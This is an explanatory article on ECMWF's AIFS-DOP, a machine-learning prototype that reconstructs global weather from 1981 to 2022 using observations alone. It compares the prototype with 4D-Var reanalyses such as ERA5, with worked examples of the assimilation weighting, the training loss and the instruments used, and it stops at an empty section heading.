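# ECMWF's test of machine learning for reconstructing past weather from observations alone

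## What a reanalysis is and why ECMWF tried to make one without a weather model

A reanalysis is a reconstruction of past weather on a regular grid, usually over several decades. In July 2026 scientists at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which makes global forecasts for its member states, published a preprint about one made with a neural network, *Global reanalysis from observations alone with machine learning*. The network, AIFS-DOP, learned from weather observations instead of from an earlier reanalysis, and it estimated the state of the global atmosphere every six hours from 1981 to 2022 on a grid of about 112 km. These figures come from ECMWF's summary of the preprint, *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis*, which describes the dataset as a proof of concept and a possible complement to established reanalyses.

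Producers of established reanalyses rely on a weather model, a program that uses the laws of physics to compute how the atmosphere changes over time. They need it because instruments leave most of the atmosphere unmeasured. AIFS-DOP does not use a weather model, so how interesting the experiment is depends on how much such a model contributes to a reanalysis.

### From scattered measurements to a map

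Weather stations, ships, buoys, aircraft and radiosondes (balloon-borne instruments that measure temperature, humidity and wind as they rise) record roughly what a weather map shows, but at irregular places and times, and there are few of them over oceans, deserts and the polar regions. Satellites cover the whole globe, but a satellite sounder measures radiance, the infrared or microwave radiation that reaches it from below. Meteorologists often convert radiance into a brightness temperature, the temperature of a black body that would emit the same amount. Each channel of the sounder collects radiation from a deep layer of air, and the amount depends on the combined effects of temperature, humidity, cloud and the surface below.

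Quite different columns of air can therefore produce the same radiances. *Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations* (McNally, Lessig and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "null space" for the fine vertical structure that does not affect the measurement. More radiances of the same kind do not recover this structure.

The problem is worse because there are far more unknowns than observations. ECMWF's operational forecasts start from a grid with about 9 km spacing and 137 levels. Covering the Earth at that spacing takes roughly six million columns, so each variable has more than 800 million values. *GraphDOP* (2024), the paper on an earlier observation-only forecasting model from ECMWF, reports just over 20 million observations in each 12-hour cycle.

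Data assimilation fills in the rest. It starts with a short model forecast for the moment in question, called the background, which has a value at every grid point. It then corrects this forecast towards the observations, weighting each source according to its expected error. The corrected state is called the analysis, and the next forecast starts from it. A measurement over Canada on Monday still influences the estimate over the Atlantic on Wednesday, because the model carries its effect along with the weather.

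A case with a single number shows the weighting. Suppose that the forecast temperature at some place is 280 K with an expected error of 1 K, and that a thermometer there reads 282 K with an expected error of 2 K. The best estimate x is the one that minimises the two squared misfits, each divided by its error variance:

J(x) = ½ (x − 280)² / 1² + ½ (x − 282)² / 2²

Setting the derivative to zero gives (x − 280) + (x − 282)/4 = 0, so x = 280.4 K. The analysis moves one fifth of the way towards the thermometer because the forecast accounts for one fifth of the total error variance (1 out of 1 + 4). The inverse variances add to 1 + ¼ = 1.25, so the error of the analysis is 1/√1.25, or about 0.9 K. This is smaller than the error of either source alone, provided the two errors are independent and neither source is biased.

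Suppose a second place some distance away has no thermometer, and the forecast there is also 280 K with an error of 1 K. If forecast errors at the two places have a correlation of 0.5, the correction at the second place is half as large, 0.2 K, and the error shrinks only from 1 K to about 0.97 K. So assimilation spreads a measurement into the gap around it, but the value in the gap still comes almost entirely from the model. Farther away, where the correlation drops to zero, the analysis is the same as the forecast, including any bias the model has.

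Four-dimensional variational data assimilation, or 4D-Var, does this for the whole atmosphere and over a window of time. ECMWF introduced it in 1997. The method searches for the state at the start of the window that minimises the cost function

J(x₀) = ½ (x₀ − xᵇ)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x₀ − xᵇ) + ½ Σᵢ [yᵢ − Hᵢ(Mᵢ(x₀))]ᵀ Rᵢ⁻¹ [yᵢ − Hᵢ(Mᵢ(x₀))]

x₀ lists all grid-point values at the start of the window, and xᵇ is the background for that moment. The matrix B contains the expected errors of the background and their correlations (the 1 K and the 0.5 in the example). The index i runs over the observation times in the window, and yᵢ is the set of observations at time i. Mᵢ is the weather model, which carries x₀ forward to time i. Hᵢ is the observation operator, which computes what the instruments would have measured if the model state were true. For a satellite, it computes radiances from temperature, humidity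 and other variables. Rᵢ contains the expected errors of the observations, Σᵢ sums over the observation times, ᵀ marks a vector's transpose and ⁻¹ a matrix's inverse. The first half of the expression penalises distance from the background forecast, and the second half penalises distance from the observations.

The weather model is part of the second half, so the search considers only sequences of weather that the model could have produced. A wind measurement late in the window changes the pressure and temperature at the start of the window in whatever way the model's equations require. *Fifty years of data assimilation at ECMWF* contrasts this with the scheme that 4D-Var replaced, which treated all observations in a window as simultaneous and could not guarantee that the resulting fields agreed with the model's dynamics. 4D-Var takes more computing time, which ECMWF limits by alternating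 runs of the full model with faster searches that use a simplified, linear version at lower resolution.

For a reanalysis, a centre runs this machinery over decades of archived observations with one fixed version of the model and the method. The analyses that a forecasting centre made at the time are not a good substitute, because every upgrade of its system could have left a step in the record that looks like a change in climate. Even in a reanalysis, the observing network still varies, as satellites have come and gone throughout the period.

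### ERA5 and its successor

ECMWF produces ERA5, its fifth-generation reanalysis, for the European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service. ERA5 provides hourly fields from 1940 to about five days before the present, on a 31 km grid with 137 vertical levels. According to *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* (2026), it runs a 4D-Var analysis every 12 hours, uses a ten-member ensemble to estimate how background errors vary with the day's weather, and produces six to nine days of reanalysis per day of computing.

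The series began in 1995 with ERA-15, which covered only 1979 to 1993 (ECMWF, *Reanalysis*, 2026). Trust in reanalyses took time to build. *Toward Future Reanalyses That Meet Evolving Needs* (Nakamura, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025), which summarises an international conference of reanalysis producers and users, notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change advised caution about using them for climate trends in its fourth assessment report, in 2007. The Panel's sixth report often used them as a main line of evidence, and sometimes as the only one. Energy companies use reanalyses to judge sites for renewable power, and forecasters in Australia have calibrated flood models with ERA5. Copernicus uses ERA5 for its climate rankings, which place 2025 as Europe's third warmest year since 1940. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) cites a 2024 study that conservatively estimated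 ERA5's marginal value to society at more than €1 billion a year.

ERA5 also supplies the training data for most AI weather models, including ECMWF's own Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Developers train a network to predict ERA5 fields some hours ahead from the fields at one moment, adjusting it until the error is small. ERA5 is often the standard for evaluating these models too. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, requires participants to train their AI components on ERA5 alone and then evaluates the output against ERA5. It acknowledges that observations poorly constrain ERA5's surface precipitation and some of its climate trends. Under such rules, a model that reproduced ERA5's rainfall errors would score well.

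ERA5's successor, ERA6, was in production in 2026. It has a grid spacing of 14 km and adds an ocean component to the atmosphere, land and ocean waves that ERA5 covers. The ocean component has a quarter-degree grid with 75 levels and takes its initial conditions from a separate ocean reanalysis, ORAS6. ERA6 will reach back to at least 1950, and ECMWF expects to publish the first portion, from 2007 onwards, towards the end of 2027. AIFS-DOP is not part of the plan to replace ERA5.

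### The case for learning from observations directly

ECMWF's research on observation-only models, which it calls AI-DOP (Artificial Intelligence Direct Observation Prediction), began with forecasting, and reanalysis came into it late. In April 2026, a slide in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) had a diagram of the approach with the output labelled "Forecasts" and "(+ reanalysis?)" underneath. The motives for forecasting this way carry over fairly well to reanalysis, because a forecast begins from an analysis and a reanalysis is a long series of analyses.

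One motive concerns the observation operator, the H in the cost function. To use a radiance, 4D-Var needs an explicit formula that calculates the measurement from the model's variables. *AI-DOP*, an article in ECMWF's newsletter by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, lists simplified operators among the reasons why assimilation leaves some of the value in satellite data unused, along with the difficulty of representing uncertainties and the volume of the data. Cloud is the classic problem because infrared radiances respond to it sharply and nonlinearly, and conventional systems have made limited use of them in cloudy regions. A network does not need such a formula because, if a pattern in cloudy radiances regularly occurs with a certain wind or temperature, it can learn the association from examples. The movement of the clouds then provides information about the weather system beneath.

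Much of the available data is also never used. ECMWF receives around 800 million observations each day, of which about 60 million pass quality control and become available to its forecasting system, according to Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues in *From space to forecast*. For ERA5, 4D-Var assimilates less than 5% of available observations, according to Boucher and colleagues. These proportions probably exaggerate the loss, because neighbouring satellite measurements repeat much of the same information and some of what ECMWF rejects is bad data. But McNally and colleagues describe operational centres discarding observations because their errors do not fit the assumed statistics, or because the physics of the measurement is too hard to relate to the model's variables. Some real information must be lost in those cases.

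The reason ECMWF's scientists stress most for working without a weather model is that an AI model trained on ERA5 learns from a mixture of observations and an older weather model. McNally and colleagues say this gives it an "implicit, unknown and unquantified dependence" on the physics-based models with which it competes. Evaluations against weather stations have found persistent errors in ERA5's near-surface wind and precipitation, and a network trained to match ERA5 is also trained to match those errors. In their April 2026 slides, Boucher and colleagues observe that the many AI models trained on ERA5 have different architectures but nearly the same skill, which would make sense if the training data had become the limit. They say the way past ERA5 is either to wait for ERA6 or to use the observations directly. They also cite George Craig's estimate, from a 2025 ECMWF workshop, that better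 models could extend useful forecasts by one to two days and better initial conditions by four to five, though the estimate does not show whether a network could achieve those gains.

Reconstructing the Earth's atmosphere without a physical model could also help climate researchers, because the result would at least have different errors from existing reanalyses. Scientists gauge the uncertainty of reanalyses partly by comparing them with one another, and Nakamura and colleagues recommend maintaining a variety of them for this reason. But the existing ones all combine physics-based models with largely the same observations. Mars is an extreme example of the problem. Three reanalyses of its atmosphere cover the past twenty Earth years, but *MarsNet* (2026) points out that wherever observations are sparse, a reanalysis can be no more independent than its model, so none of the three is an obvious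 choice of truth for training a neural network.

The independence of such a reanalysis would also depend on how the data were prepared. ECMWF's scientists checked certain conventional observations in *GraphDOP*'s training set against ERA5 to remove gross outliers. They acknowledged that this creates a partial dependence on ERA5 and expected to remove it later. The dependence is much smaller than training on ERA5's fields would create, but it makes "observations alone" a matter of degree.

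The first trial of the idea, in July 2024, gave some reason to think that a network could infer conditions nobody had measured. McNally and colleagues trained a network on satellite data and surface reports, then gave it 12 hours of satellite data with no wind measurements and had it predict the surface wind over the next 12 hours. It had learned from past cases which winds go with which satellite radiances. For a deep low over Europe in February 2022, it predicted a recognisable pattern of winds that followed the rapid changes at the stations, with some errors in strength and direction. The scientists judged this single event by eye, so the trial showed little more than that the idea was plausible.

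A reanalysis is a complete grid that includes quantities the satellites did not measure, so one argument from 2024 is weaker when applied to it. McNally and colleagues reasoned that a network that predicts observations avoids the null-space problem because it does not have to produce such a grid. That is reasonable for a forecast of station temperatures. In a reanalysis, however, AIFS-DOP has to supply fine vertical structure that leaves no trace in the radiances. It can only do so from relationships that the network learned where other instruments, mostly radiosondes and aircraft, did measure that structure.

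### What a physical model supplies

This is where the case for the traditional method is strongest. The equations of motion hold over the Southern Ocean in 1981 just as they do over Germany in 2022. A network learns its relationships from the places and years with data, and these are not guaranteed to hold elsewhere. ECMWF's *New ORAS6 ocean reanalysis supporting forecasting and climate monitoring* makes a similar point about the ocean, where measurements are scarcer than in the atmosphere. It says numerical models are used because it is hard to get a consistent and complete picture from uneven observations alone, especially in the early decades. ERA5 begins in 1940, nearly forty years before the modern satellite era. The AIFS-DOP prototype begins in 1981, after that era had started, so it does not test the method on the earlier decades, which are the hardest to reconstruct.

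Physical laws also tie the variables together. Away from the equator and the surface, for example, the large-scale wind blows nearly along the lines of equal pressure, at a speed that depends on how close together those lines are. The weather model in 4D-Var enforces relationships like this one, but a network has to learn them from separate measurements of wind, temperature and pressure, mostly taken at different places, and may learn them only roughly.

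*MarsNet* accepts the complaint about reanalyses but still builds in what classical data assimilation provides, letting learning adjust this only where the observations constrain it. That seems prudent for Mars, which has few observations. The Earth is far better observed, but it is unclear how many observations a network needs before it can safely do without this built-in structure.

However, the weather model inside a reanalysis is only partly based on physical laws. It uses simplified formulas for clouds, turbulence near the ground and other processes too small for its grid, and these formulas cause much of its bias. Assimilation can also violate physical laws. Nakamura and colleagues list the conservation of mass and energy among the long-standing problems of conventional reanalyses. Both approaches are therefore imperfect ways of guessing at what nobody measured, one with errors in its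 formulas and the other with errors in its learned associations. They are hard to compare because the gaps that matter most have no measurements to check against.

In its summary of the preprint, ECMWF states that ERA5 and ERA6 will continue to provide the "trusted foundation" for weather and climate applications, and presents the observation-only method as a way to make experiments quicker and production more flexible. The conference that Nakamura and colleagues summarise listed continued investment in traditional reanalyses first among its recommendations on production. The research has moved faster in forecasting. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) reports that by November 2026 AI-DOP models were running every day on live observations, though still as a prototype.

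### Whether to call it a reanalysis

Some scientists would not call AIFS-DOP's output a reanalysis. In April 2026, three months before the preprint, Abel, Thompson and colleagues argued in *Reanalyses in the Age of Machine Learning* (*Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society*) that the term should belong only to datasets that "explicitly blend observations with models through data assimilation". They call the growing number of products that resemble reanalyses but don't meet this test "reanalysis adjacent".

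Abel and colleagues worry that using the word "reanalysis" more loosely would add to existing confusion. Even in a true reanalysis, observations constrain some variables closely and others hardly at all. Specialists know which are which, but many newer users, particularly in machine learning, do not. These users may train or test a model on a variable that is mostly another model's output and believe that it was measured. Abel and colleagues want producers to classify variables by how far observations constrain them and to document the uncertainty of each.

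The definition is close to the one reanalysis producers already use. Nakamura and colleagues describe reanalysis as relying on a consistent data assimilation system over a long period. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024), a mathematical text, describes it more broadly as producing, in retrospect, an estimate of a system's trajectory or the probability of its states given the observations. That description doesn't require physics, but the same text lists the use of information from the model dynamics as an important feature of the estimate.

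The prototype meets the broad definition but not the strict one, at least on a plain reading, since it contains no physics-based forecast and no explicit weighting of forecast against observations. One could argue that the blending still happens inside the network. Boucher and colleagues describe the first stage of GraphDOP, the predecessor of AIFS-DOP, as a learned data assimilation function and the next as a learned forecast model. AIFS-DOP also processes the preceding 30 hours of observations for each analysis, so older measurements can still affect the result, much as they do through the background in 4D-Var. The strict definition still excludes the prototype because it requires the blending to be explicit. That requirement makes some sense, because the matrices B and R in 4D-Var specify how much weight each source gets, and the network has no such matrices to inspect. ECMWF's scientists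 have, however, traced backwards through GraphDOP to find which observations influenced a particular forecast.

The prototype, AIFS-DOP, also differs from usual practice by using only observations made before the time it is reconstructing, as a forecaster would have to. A reanalysis can use later observations too. ERA5's analysis for midnight (universal time) uses observations from a window that runs from 21:00 to 09:00, so it includes nine hours of later observations.

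ECMWF calls the dataset a "prototype reanalysis" and a "machine-learning reanalysis", which gives users some warning. But Abel and colleagues ask for an account of how much of each variable came from measurements, and these labels don't provide that. For the prototype, the account would have to separate what the instruments recorded in a given week from what came from patterns the network learned in training.

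## How AIFS-DOP learns the atmosphere from observations

ECMWF's scientists train AIFS-DOP as a forecasting model. They give it observations from a stretch of past weather, have it predict the observations of the next few hours, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until the error is small. The maps in the prototype reanalysis are a by-product of this training. To predict what a satellite or thermometer will measure next, the network has to estimate the state of the atmosphere, and the scientists save that estimate on a grid.

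### From the 2024 proposal to AIFS-DOP

McNally and colleagues proposed the scheme in July 2024. An early account in ECMWF's newsletter described the research as at "a very early stage" and said the first question was how much forecasting skill observations alone could provide. It also suggested that the scheme might treat clouds and turbulence better, since a network could learn their effects from measurements instead of relying on simplified formulas. In *An update on AI–DOP* that winter, McNally, Lessig and colleagues reported the first skilful medium-range forecasts made purely from observations.

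GraphDOP, described in a December 2024 paper, could make skilful forecasts up to five days ahead. A year later it was close to ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), at short range. Boucher and colleagues compared the two over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in June 2022. GraphDOP's forecasts of temperature two metres above the ground started with a typical error of 1.8 K, against 2.4 K for the IFS at the same resolution. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which GraphDOP's errors grew faster. The surface comparison slightly favours GraphDOP because it learned to predict station readings in particular, and its errors were larger in winter. Still, a reanalysis needs only the first few hours of a forecast, when the method does best.

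Boucher and colleagues showed a first experiment with the next model, AIFS-DOP, in April 2026. In June, *Enhanced land surface data exploitation using machine learning in weather prediction systems* (de Rosnay, 2026) presented it as the version that ECMWF was exploring for reanalysis, and the paper on the model appeared the same month. *Predecir el tiempo directamente desde las observaciones* (Rivera, 2026) describes AIFS-DOP's medium-range forecasts as competitive with the IFS on several measures, with the best results in the tropics. Rivera, who worked for many years as a meteorologist at Spain's state weather agency, adds that the test covered a single year, 2021 to 2022, and used the IFS of that time.

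The new model takes its structure from AIFS, which Lang, Alexe and colleagues trained on complete maps from ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses (*AIFS*, 2024). ECMWF has run AIFS operationally since February 2025. Its developers have moved it to Anemoi, open-source software built by ECMWF and several European weather services. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), Anemoi handles every step from building training datasets to running finished models in real time.

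In April 2026 the developers were still adding support to Anemoi for observations at their actual positions, which GraphDOP requires. This is probably why AIFS-DOP uses observations on a grid. The software can treat gridded observations much like maps from ERA5, apart from the gaps.

| | GraphDOP | AIFS-DOP |
|---|---|---|
| Position of an observation | Its own latitude and longitude | A cell of a fixed grid |
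| Input | One 12-hour window | Five six-hour windows, one after another |
| Output of one step | The next 12 hours, since 2025 in four three-hour chunks | A grid for the next six hours |
| Complete map | Only when the user supplies grid coordinates | At every step |

### One pass through the network

GraphDOP and AIFS-DOP both have an encoder, a processor and a decoder, as AIFS does. The GraphDOP paper describes these parts in detail, but AIFS-DOP's may differ in size and in how they are connected.

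AIFS-DOP needs its observations on a grid before they reach the encoder. Boucher and colleagues describe one grid for every six hours, with a missing-value marker wherever an instrument measured nothing. The O96 grid has 40,320 points about 111 km apart. A layer for radiosonde temperatures at one height would be almost all markers. A layer for one channel of a satellite sounder would have values along the broad strips the satellite passed over and markers in between.

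Gridding reduces the number of observations. Each grid point represents roughly 12,600 square kilometres, and each cell holds only one value per layer, so multiple measurements from the same cell and six-hour period must be combined, or one must be chosen. The slides call the result a "very depleted set" of observations. The early results were still promising, mainly because errors grew more slowly as the forecast went on. GraphDOP, by contrast, keeps the exact position of each observation. It links the observation to the nearest point of an internal mesh, records the direction and distance, and rebuilds all these links for every new batch of data.

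The encoder converts the observations into a latent state, a set of numbers attached to the points of the mesh. In *GraphDOP*, a small network for each instrument first puts its channels into a common format, and a graph network then passes the results to the mesh. Every mesh point carries 1,024 numbers, about 41 million in all. Rivera points out that these numbers need not correspond to temperature, wind or humidity, because training selects them only for their usefulness in prediction.

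The processor moves the latent state forward in time. It is a transformer, a network that updates the numbers at each point with a weighted mixture of the numbers at nearby points, and computes the weights from the numbers themselves. Repeated updates can carry a front or a jet stream across the mesh. GraphDOP at first covered 12 hours in a single step, and its forecasts became sharper and more accurate when the developers divided this into three-hour steps.

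The decoder converts the latent state back into measurements. ECMWF describes AIFS-DOP's output as gridded predictions "in observation space", which means that every cell receives a value for each quantity the instruments measure, including satellite radiances. In 4D-Var, the observation operator H does this conversion with an explicit formula, and Boucher and colleagues call GraphDOP's decoder a set of learned observation operators. For a reanalysis, the decoder can therefore output only quantities that occur in the training observations. ERA5, for instance, takes vertical air motion from its weather model. There are hardly any routine measurements of it, so a user of AIFS-DOP's output would have to calculate it from the horizontal winds.

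### The training loss

The loss is the number that training reduces. GraphDOP's is a weighted average of squared errors over all the observations in the target window. For a fixed grid with gaps, such as AIFS-DOP's, the same loss takes this form:

L = (1/N) Σ w(v) · m(t,v,g) · [y(t,v,g) − ŷ(t,v,g)]²

The sum runs over target windows t, measured quantities v (such as surface pressure or one satellite channel) and grid cells g. The observation is y, and the network's prediction of it is ŷ. The factor m is 1 where an observation exists and 0 elsewhere, so a cell without a measurement adds nothing to the loss. N is a count that turns the sum into an average. In GraphDOP, the weight w(v) combines a factor for the instrument with one for the channel.

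These weights resemble the observation errors in 4D-Var's matrix R, but R determines how far the analysis moves towards an instrument's measurements, whereas the weights apply to the loss. GraphDOP's developers chose their weights by experiment to balance the channels' contributions to the loss, and a larger weight makes accurate prediction of that channel more important. How much the network relies on a channel as input is a separate matter, determined during training. If a channel is too noisy to be a good guide to the next few hours, relying on it increases the loss, so training reduces its influence.

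Random errors in the target observations do limited harm because they largely cancel over many examples, but constant errors do not. If all radiosondes read 0.5 K too warm, a network would have a lower loss if it predicted 0.5 K too much than if it predicted the true temperature. In 4D-Var, the weather model partly counteracts such a bias, although it has biases of its own.

Two further features of GraphDOP's training are relevant to reconstruction. The developers randomly removed a quarter of the satellite observations and half of the conventional ones from every input and output window to keep the network from overfitting. This should also make it less dependent on any one station, which is useful when the observing network changes over the decades. In the last tenth of the training, they fed the network's predictions back in as input and lengthened the sequence step by step, so that the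 loss covered several consecutive windows.

### Why the output is a complete map

A model trained on ERA5 has a target value at every grid point, and *Learning from nature* (2025), a study of GraphDOP's internal representations, notes that it also learns the physical relationships used to fill the gaps between observations. AIFS-DOP is trained without such complete maps. Over a stretch of ocean where nobody measured the wind, its loss has no term for the wind, so training does not penalize even absurd values there.

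It nevertheless produces reasonable values there, mainly because it uses the same weights at every location. For example, suppose a network has a single weight, w, and multiplies a satellite's brightness temperature by w to predict the air temperature six hours later, with both expressed as departures from normal. The satellite passes over two places, A and B, every day, but the station at A reports only on Monday and the station at B only on Tuesday.

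| | Satellite | Station | Network, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Monday | +2.0 K | +3.2 K | +3.1 K |
| B, Monday | +1.0 K | no report | +1.6 K |
| A, Tuesday | −0.5 K | no report | −0.8 K |
| B, Tuesday | −1.0 K | −1.4 K | −1.6 K |

The loss has two terms, one for each report:

(3.2 − 2w)² + (−1.4 + w)²

It is smallest at w = 1.56, and this value gives the last column. Nobody measured the air temperature at B on Monday, but the network can estimate it by applying the weight it learned from the two reports to the satellite measurement there. At a third place, C, which has no station, the same weight turns a satellite departure of +3.0 K into an air temperature departure of +4.7 K. If each place had its own weight (1.6 for A and 1.4 for B), the network would match both reports exactly but could not estimate the air temperature at C.

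The estimate of +4.7 K may still be wrong. If C is in the middle of an ocean, and the air there warms by only 1 K for each kelvin of brightness temperature, the true departure is 3.0 K. The network is then 1.7 K too warm, but this error does not increase the loss. A complete map is therefore not evidence of accuracy. With its many inputs and weights, AIFS-DOP can learn that land and sea behave differently, but only from measurements that show the difference. A few ships, buoys and island radiosondes therefore matter much more than their number suggests.

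Other terms in the loss help indirectly. Satellites measure radiances over the empty ocean, and a network with a badly wrong state there will usually predict those radiances badly. In *Field campaign data in observation-driven AI weather prediction*, Lean, Alexe and colleagues give the example of sunglint, which is sunlight reflected from the sea in satellite images. Sunglint depends on how rough the water is, which depends on the wind, so a network that predicts it well must have some information about the wind. Weather also moves, so a low that nobody measured over the Atlantic on Monday can reach stations in Ireland on Tuesday. When training runs over several windows, an error in the low's initial position increases the loss a day later.

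GraphDOP's observations of wind at the 200 hPa pressure level, near the height of the jet streams, come mostly from radiosondes, which are very sparse over the Pacific. Yet when its developers gave it the coordinates of a regular grid, it produced a complete map of this wind 24 hours ahead, including jet streams and individual weather systems over the Pacific. Lean and colleagues take this as evidence that the network has learned how different measured variables relate to one another. That seems fair, since a network that had learned only the average jet stream would not predict the weather systems of a particular day. But where the inputs contain little information about a place, training to minimise squared error leads the network to predict something close to an average, which makes the map too smooth.

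### Cycling through 30 hours of observations

In the April 2026 experiment, AIFS-DOP took two six-hour grids as input and predicted the next one. Boucher and colleagues listed a longer input, "through background cycling", among the next steps. The version that produced the prototype uses the 30 hours before each analysis time, and the real-time version steps through five six-hour windows in order.

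AIFS-DOP forms a rough, patchy state of the atmosphere from the first window. The processor carries this state six hours forward, the model adds the second window's observations, and the process repeats through the fifth window. Polar-orbiting satellites leave gaps between their tracks in any six hours, and most radiosonde stations launch only once or twice a day, so five windows fill many gaps that a single window would leave. They also contain information about movement, since the same cloud band appears in different places in several windows. The routine is similar to ordinary data assimilation. GraphDOP has no background state, but the phrase "background cycling" suggests that AIFS-DOP uses the prediction from one window as the background for the next.

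However, the background in ordinary assimilation contains traces of observations from many days earlier, while AIFS-DOP's analysis contains nothing older than 30 hours except what training has stored in the weights. As a rough illustration, suppose that in every window new observations make up 30% of the estimate and the state carried over makes up 70%. After five windows, 0.7⁵, or 17%, of the estimate still comes from whatever the network started with, which can only be typical weather. In a region with few instruments, where new observations make up only 10%, the share is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

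A real network does not mix its inputs in fixed proportions, and very old observations add little anyway because forecast errors grow. But the cut-off should do the most harm where observations are sparsest, such as over the Southern Ocean in the early 1980s.

The short memory also has advantages. A bad observation can affect the analyses for 30 hours at most. No analysis uses the one before it, so a computer can produce them in any order, or many at once. Consecutive six-hourly analyses share 24 of their 30 hours of input, which should keep the sequence reasonably smooth even though the method doesn't require each map to develop from the previous one.

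### A short forecast in the role of an analysis

4D-Var has a background and a corrected analysis, but AIFS-DOP has only one field. Training compares this field with observations from the window after the input, so strictly speaking it is a very short forecast. With six-hour windows, the target observations are no more than six hours newer than the last input. ECMWF describes the prototype's fields as estimates of the atmospheric state and refers to each field's "analysis time", but they are closer to 4D-Var's background because no later measurement has corrected them.

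If the network were trained to reproduce the same observations it received as input, it could bring the loss to zero by copying them, and it would learn nothing about the places in between. Training it to predict later observations prevents this. Hiding some of the input observations and training the network to predict those would also prevent it, and would give an estimate for the time of the observations themselves.

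The difference between a short forecast and a true analysis is probably modest in most weather. GraphDOP matched the IFS at 12 hours, and AIFS-DOP forecasts at most six hours ahead. The difference matters more when something changes quickly, such as the pressure at the centre of a deepening storm, because the input may not include measurements from the hour being estimated.

### What later observations would add

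*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* calls an estimate filtering if it uses past observations and smoothing if it also uses later ones. It notes that smoothing is well suited to reanalysis, which is made in retrospect, but that producers often choose filtering because it needs less computing. AIFS-DOP is a filter. ERA5 is partly a smoother, because its fields for midnight and noon use nine hours of later observations and those for 06:00 and 18:00 use three.

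Adding inverse variances, as for the forecast and the thermometer, gives a rough idea of how much these extra hours help. Suppose the observations up to midnight give a temperature with an error of 1 K, and the observations after midnight, traced back with a model, would give it with an error of 1.5 K on their own. Together they have an error of 1/√(1 + 1/2.25), or 0.83 K. AIFS-DOP uses only the observations up to midnight, so its error stays at 1 K. Over Europe, where stations and aircraft report all the time, the later data would add less than this. The loss should be larger for a storm that develops over open sea and reaches a dense network of stations a few hours later. 4D-Var can use the pressure readings at the coast to correct the storm's position at midnight. AIFS-DOP can use them only in its next analyses, after the early phase of the storm has been recorded, perhaps as too weak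 or in the wrong place.

This also affects any comparison between the two datasets, since part of ERA5's advantage at a given hour may come from observations that AIFS-DOP did not have. ECMWF could probably remove this limitation of the design by training a network to reconstruct a middle window from the windows on both sides, but that network would be useless for forecasting, while the present one can do both. AIFS-DOP's analyses are also useful for research on forecasts, because a test forecast that starts from them does not benefit from later observations, whereas one that starts from ERA5's midnight fields benefits from observations made up to 09:00.

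### The real-time version

For the past year ECMWF has been connecting AI-DOP models to its live stream of observations. The system that collects and prepares these observations for 4D-Var now also supplies AI-DOP, in a ten-minute cycle. ECMWF says hourly or even half-hourly forecasts would be possible in principle. An earlier prototype with GraphDOP had already delivered forecasts ten minutes after the last observations, but it was unclear where to forecast, because the positions of future observations are not known in advance. AIFS-DOP solves this problem by forecasting on a fixed grid.

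Live data contain faults that a curated archive does not. Rivera reports that some buoys sent pressures that were far too low, which produced small false depressions in the forecasts. The developers fixed this by comparing incoming observations with an earlier AI-DOP forecast and rejecting those that disagreed too much. GraphDOP's training data went through a similar check against ERA5, so the new check might eventually replace that one and remove a remaining link to the physical model. However, it could also reject correct readings from a buoy in the path of a violent storm that the forecast missed.

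The first results are encouraging but anecdotal. The system forecast Storm Boelo of 24 and 25 October 2026 well three days ahead, including its winds and inflow of mild air. Losing large groups of observations can make the forecasts worse.

ECMWF runs two versions every day, one at about 100 km and one at about 30 km. The finer grid has the same spacing as ERA5, so a later reanalysis of this kind could use a finer grid than the prototype's 112 km if the observations from the 1980s are dense enough to support more detail.

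## The observations used and the production of the 42-year dataset

Satellites recorded far less about the atmosphere in 1981 than in 2022. The Microwave Sounding Unit (MSU) on American weather satellites of the early 1980s had four channels, while the infrared sounder IASI, first launched in 2006, has more than 8,000. The same network, with the same weights, had to reconstruct the weather for both the early and late years.

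### The instruments

ECMWF describes the prototype's training data only as a curated set of conventional and satellite observations, but it has published a fuller list for the real-time version of AIFS-DOP. The table compares that list with the main types of data that ECMWF's scientists have reformatted for machine learning.

| Type | What it measures | First available | Real-time AIFS-DOP, November 2026 |
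|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave temperature sounders | Emission from oxygen, which depends on the temperature of deep layers of air, through most clouds | MSU before 1981, AMSU-A 1998, ATMS 2011 | AMSU-A, ATMS |
| Microwave humidity sounders | Emission from water vapour | AMSU-B 1998, MHS 2005 | MHS |
| Infrared sounders | Emission from carbon dioxide and water vapour, which thick cloud blocks | HIRS before 1981, AIRS 2002, IASI 2006, CrIS 2011 | IASI, CrIS |
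| Scatterometer | Radar echo from small waves that the wind raises on the sea | ASCAT 2006 | ASCAT, as winds |
| Radio occultation | Bending of navigation-satellite signals in the atmosphere, which depends on temperature and humidity | Regularly from about 2001 | Yes |
| Atmospheric motion vectors | Wind, from the movement of clouds or water vapour between satellite images | Before 1981 | Yes |
| Surface stations, ships, buoys | Mainly pressure, temperature and wind near the surface | Before 1981 | Yes |
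| Radiosondes | Temperature, humidity and wind from the ground into the stratosphere | Before 1981 | Yes |
| Aircraft | Temperature and wind along flight routes | Before 1981, with many more from the 1990s | Yes |
| Microwave imagers | Emission that depends on water vapour, cloud water, sea ice and wind at the sea surface | 1987 | Planned |

All the sounders in the last column date from 1998 or later, so with these alone the prototype would have had no sounder data for its first 17 years. It very probably also used older sounders, since Boucher and colleagues had converted long MSU and HIRS records by the winter of 2025/26.

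Their inventory has about sixty entries, including rain radars, wave measurements and images from geostationary satellites. They point out that they had trained on only some of these, so an instrument in the inventory did not necessarily contribute to the prototype. The real-time version also uses what ECMWF calls "only a limited subset" of the available observations.

Lean and colleagues note that training has so far used data available in real time, which excludes most field campaigns (intensive measurements of one region over a few weeks). Using only real-time data makes sense for a forecasting system, but a reconstruction of the past could also use campaign data. Leaving the campaign data out, however, makes them available for independent tests.

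### Training years and test years

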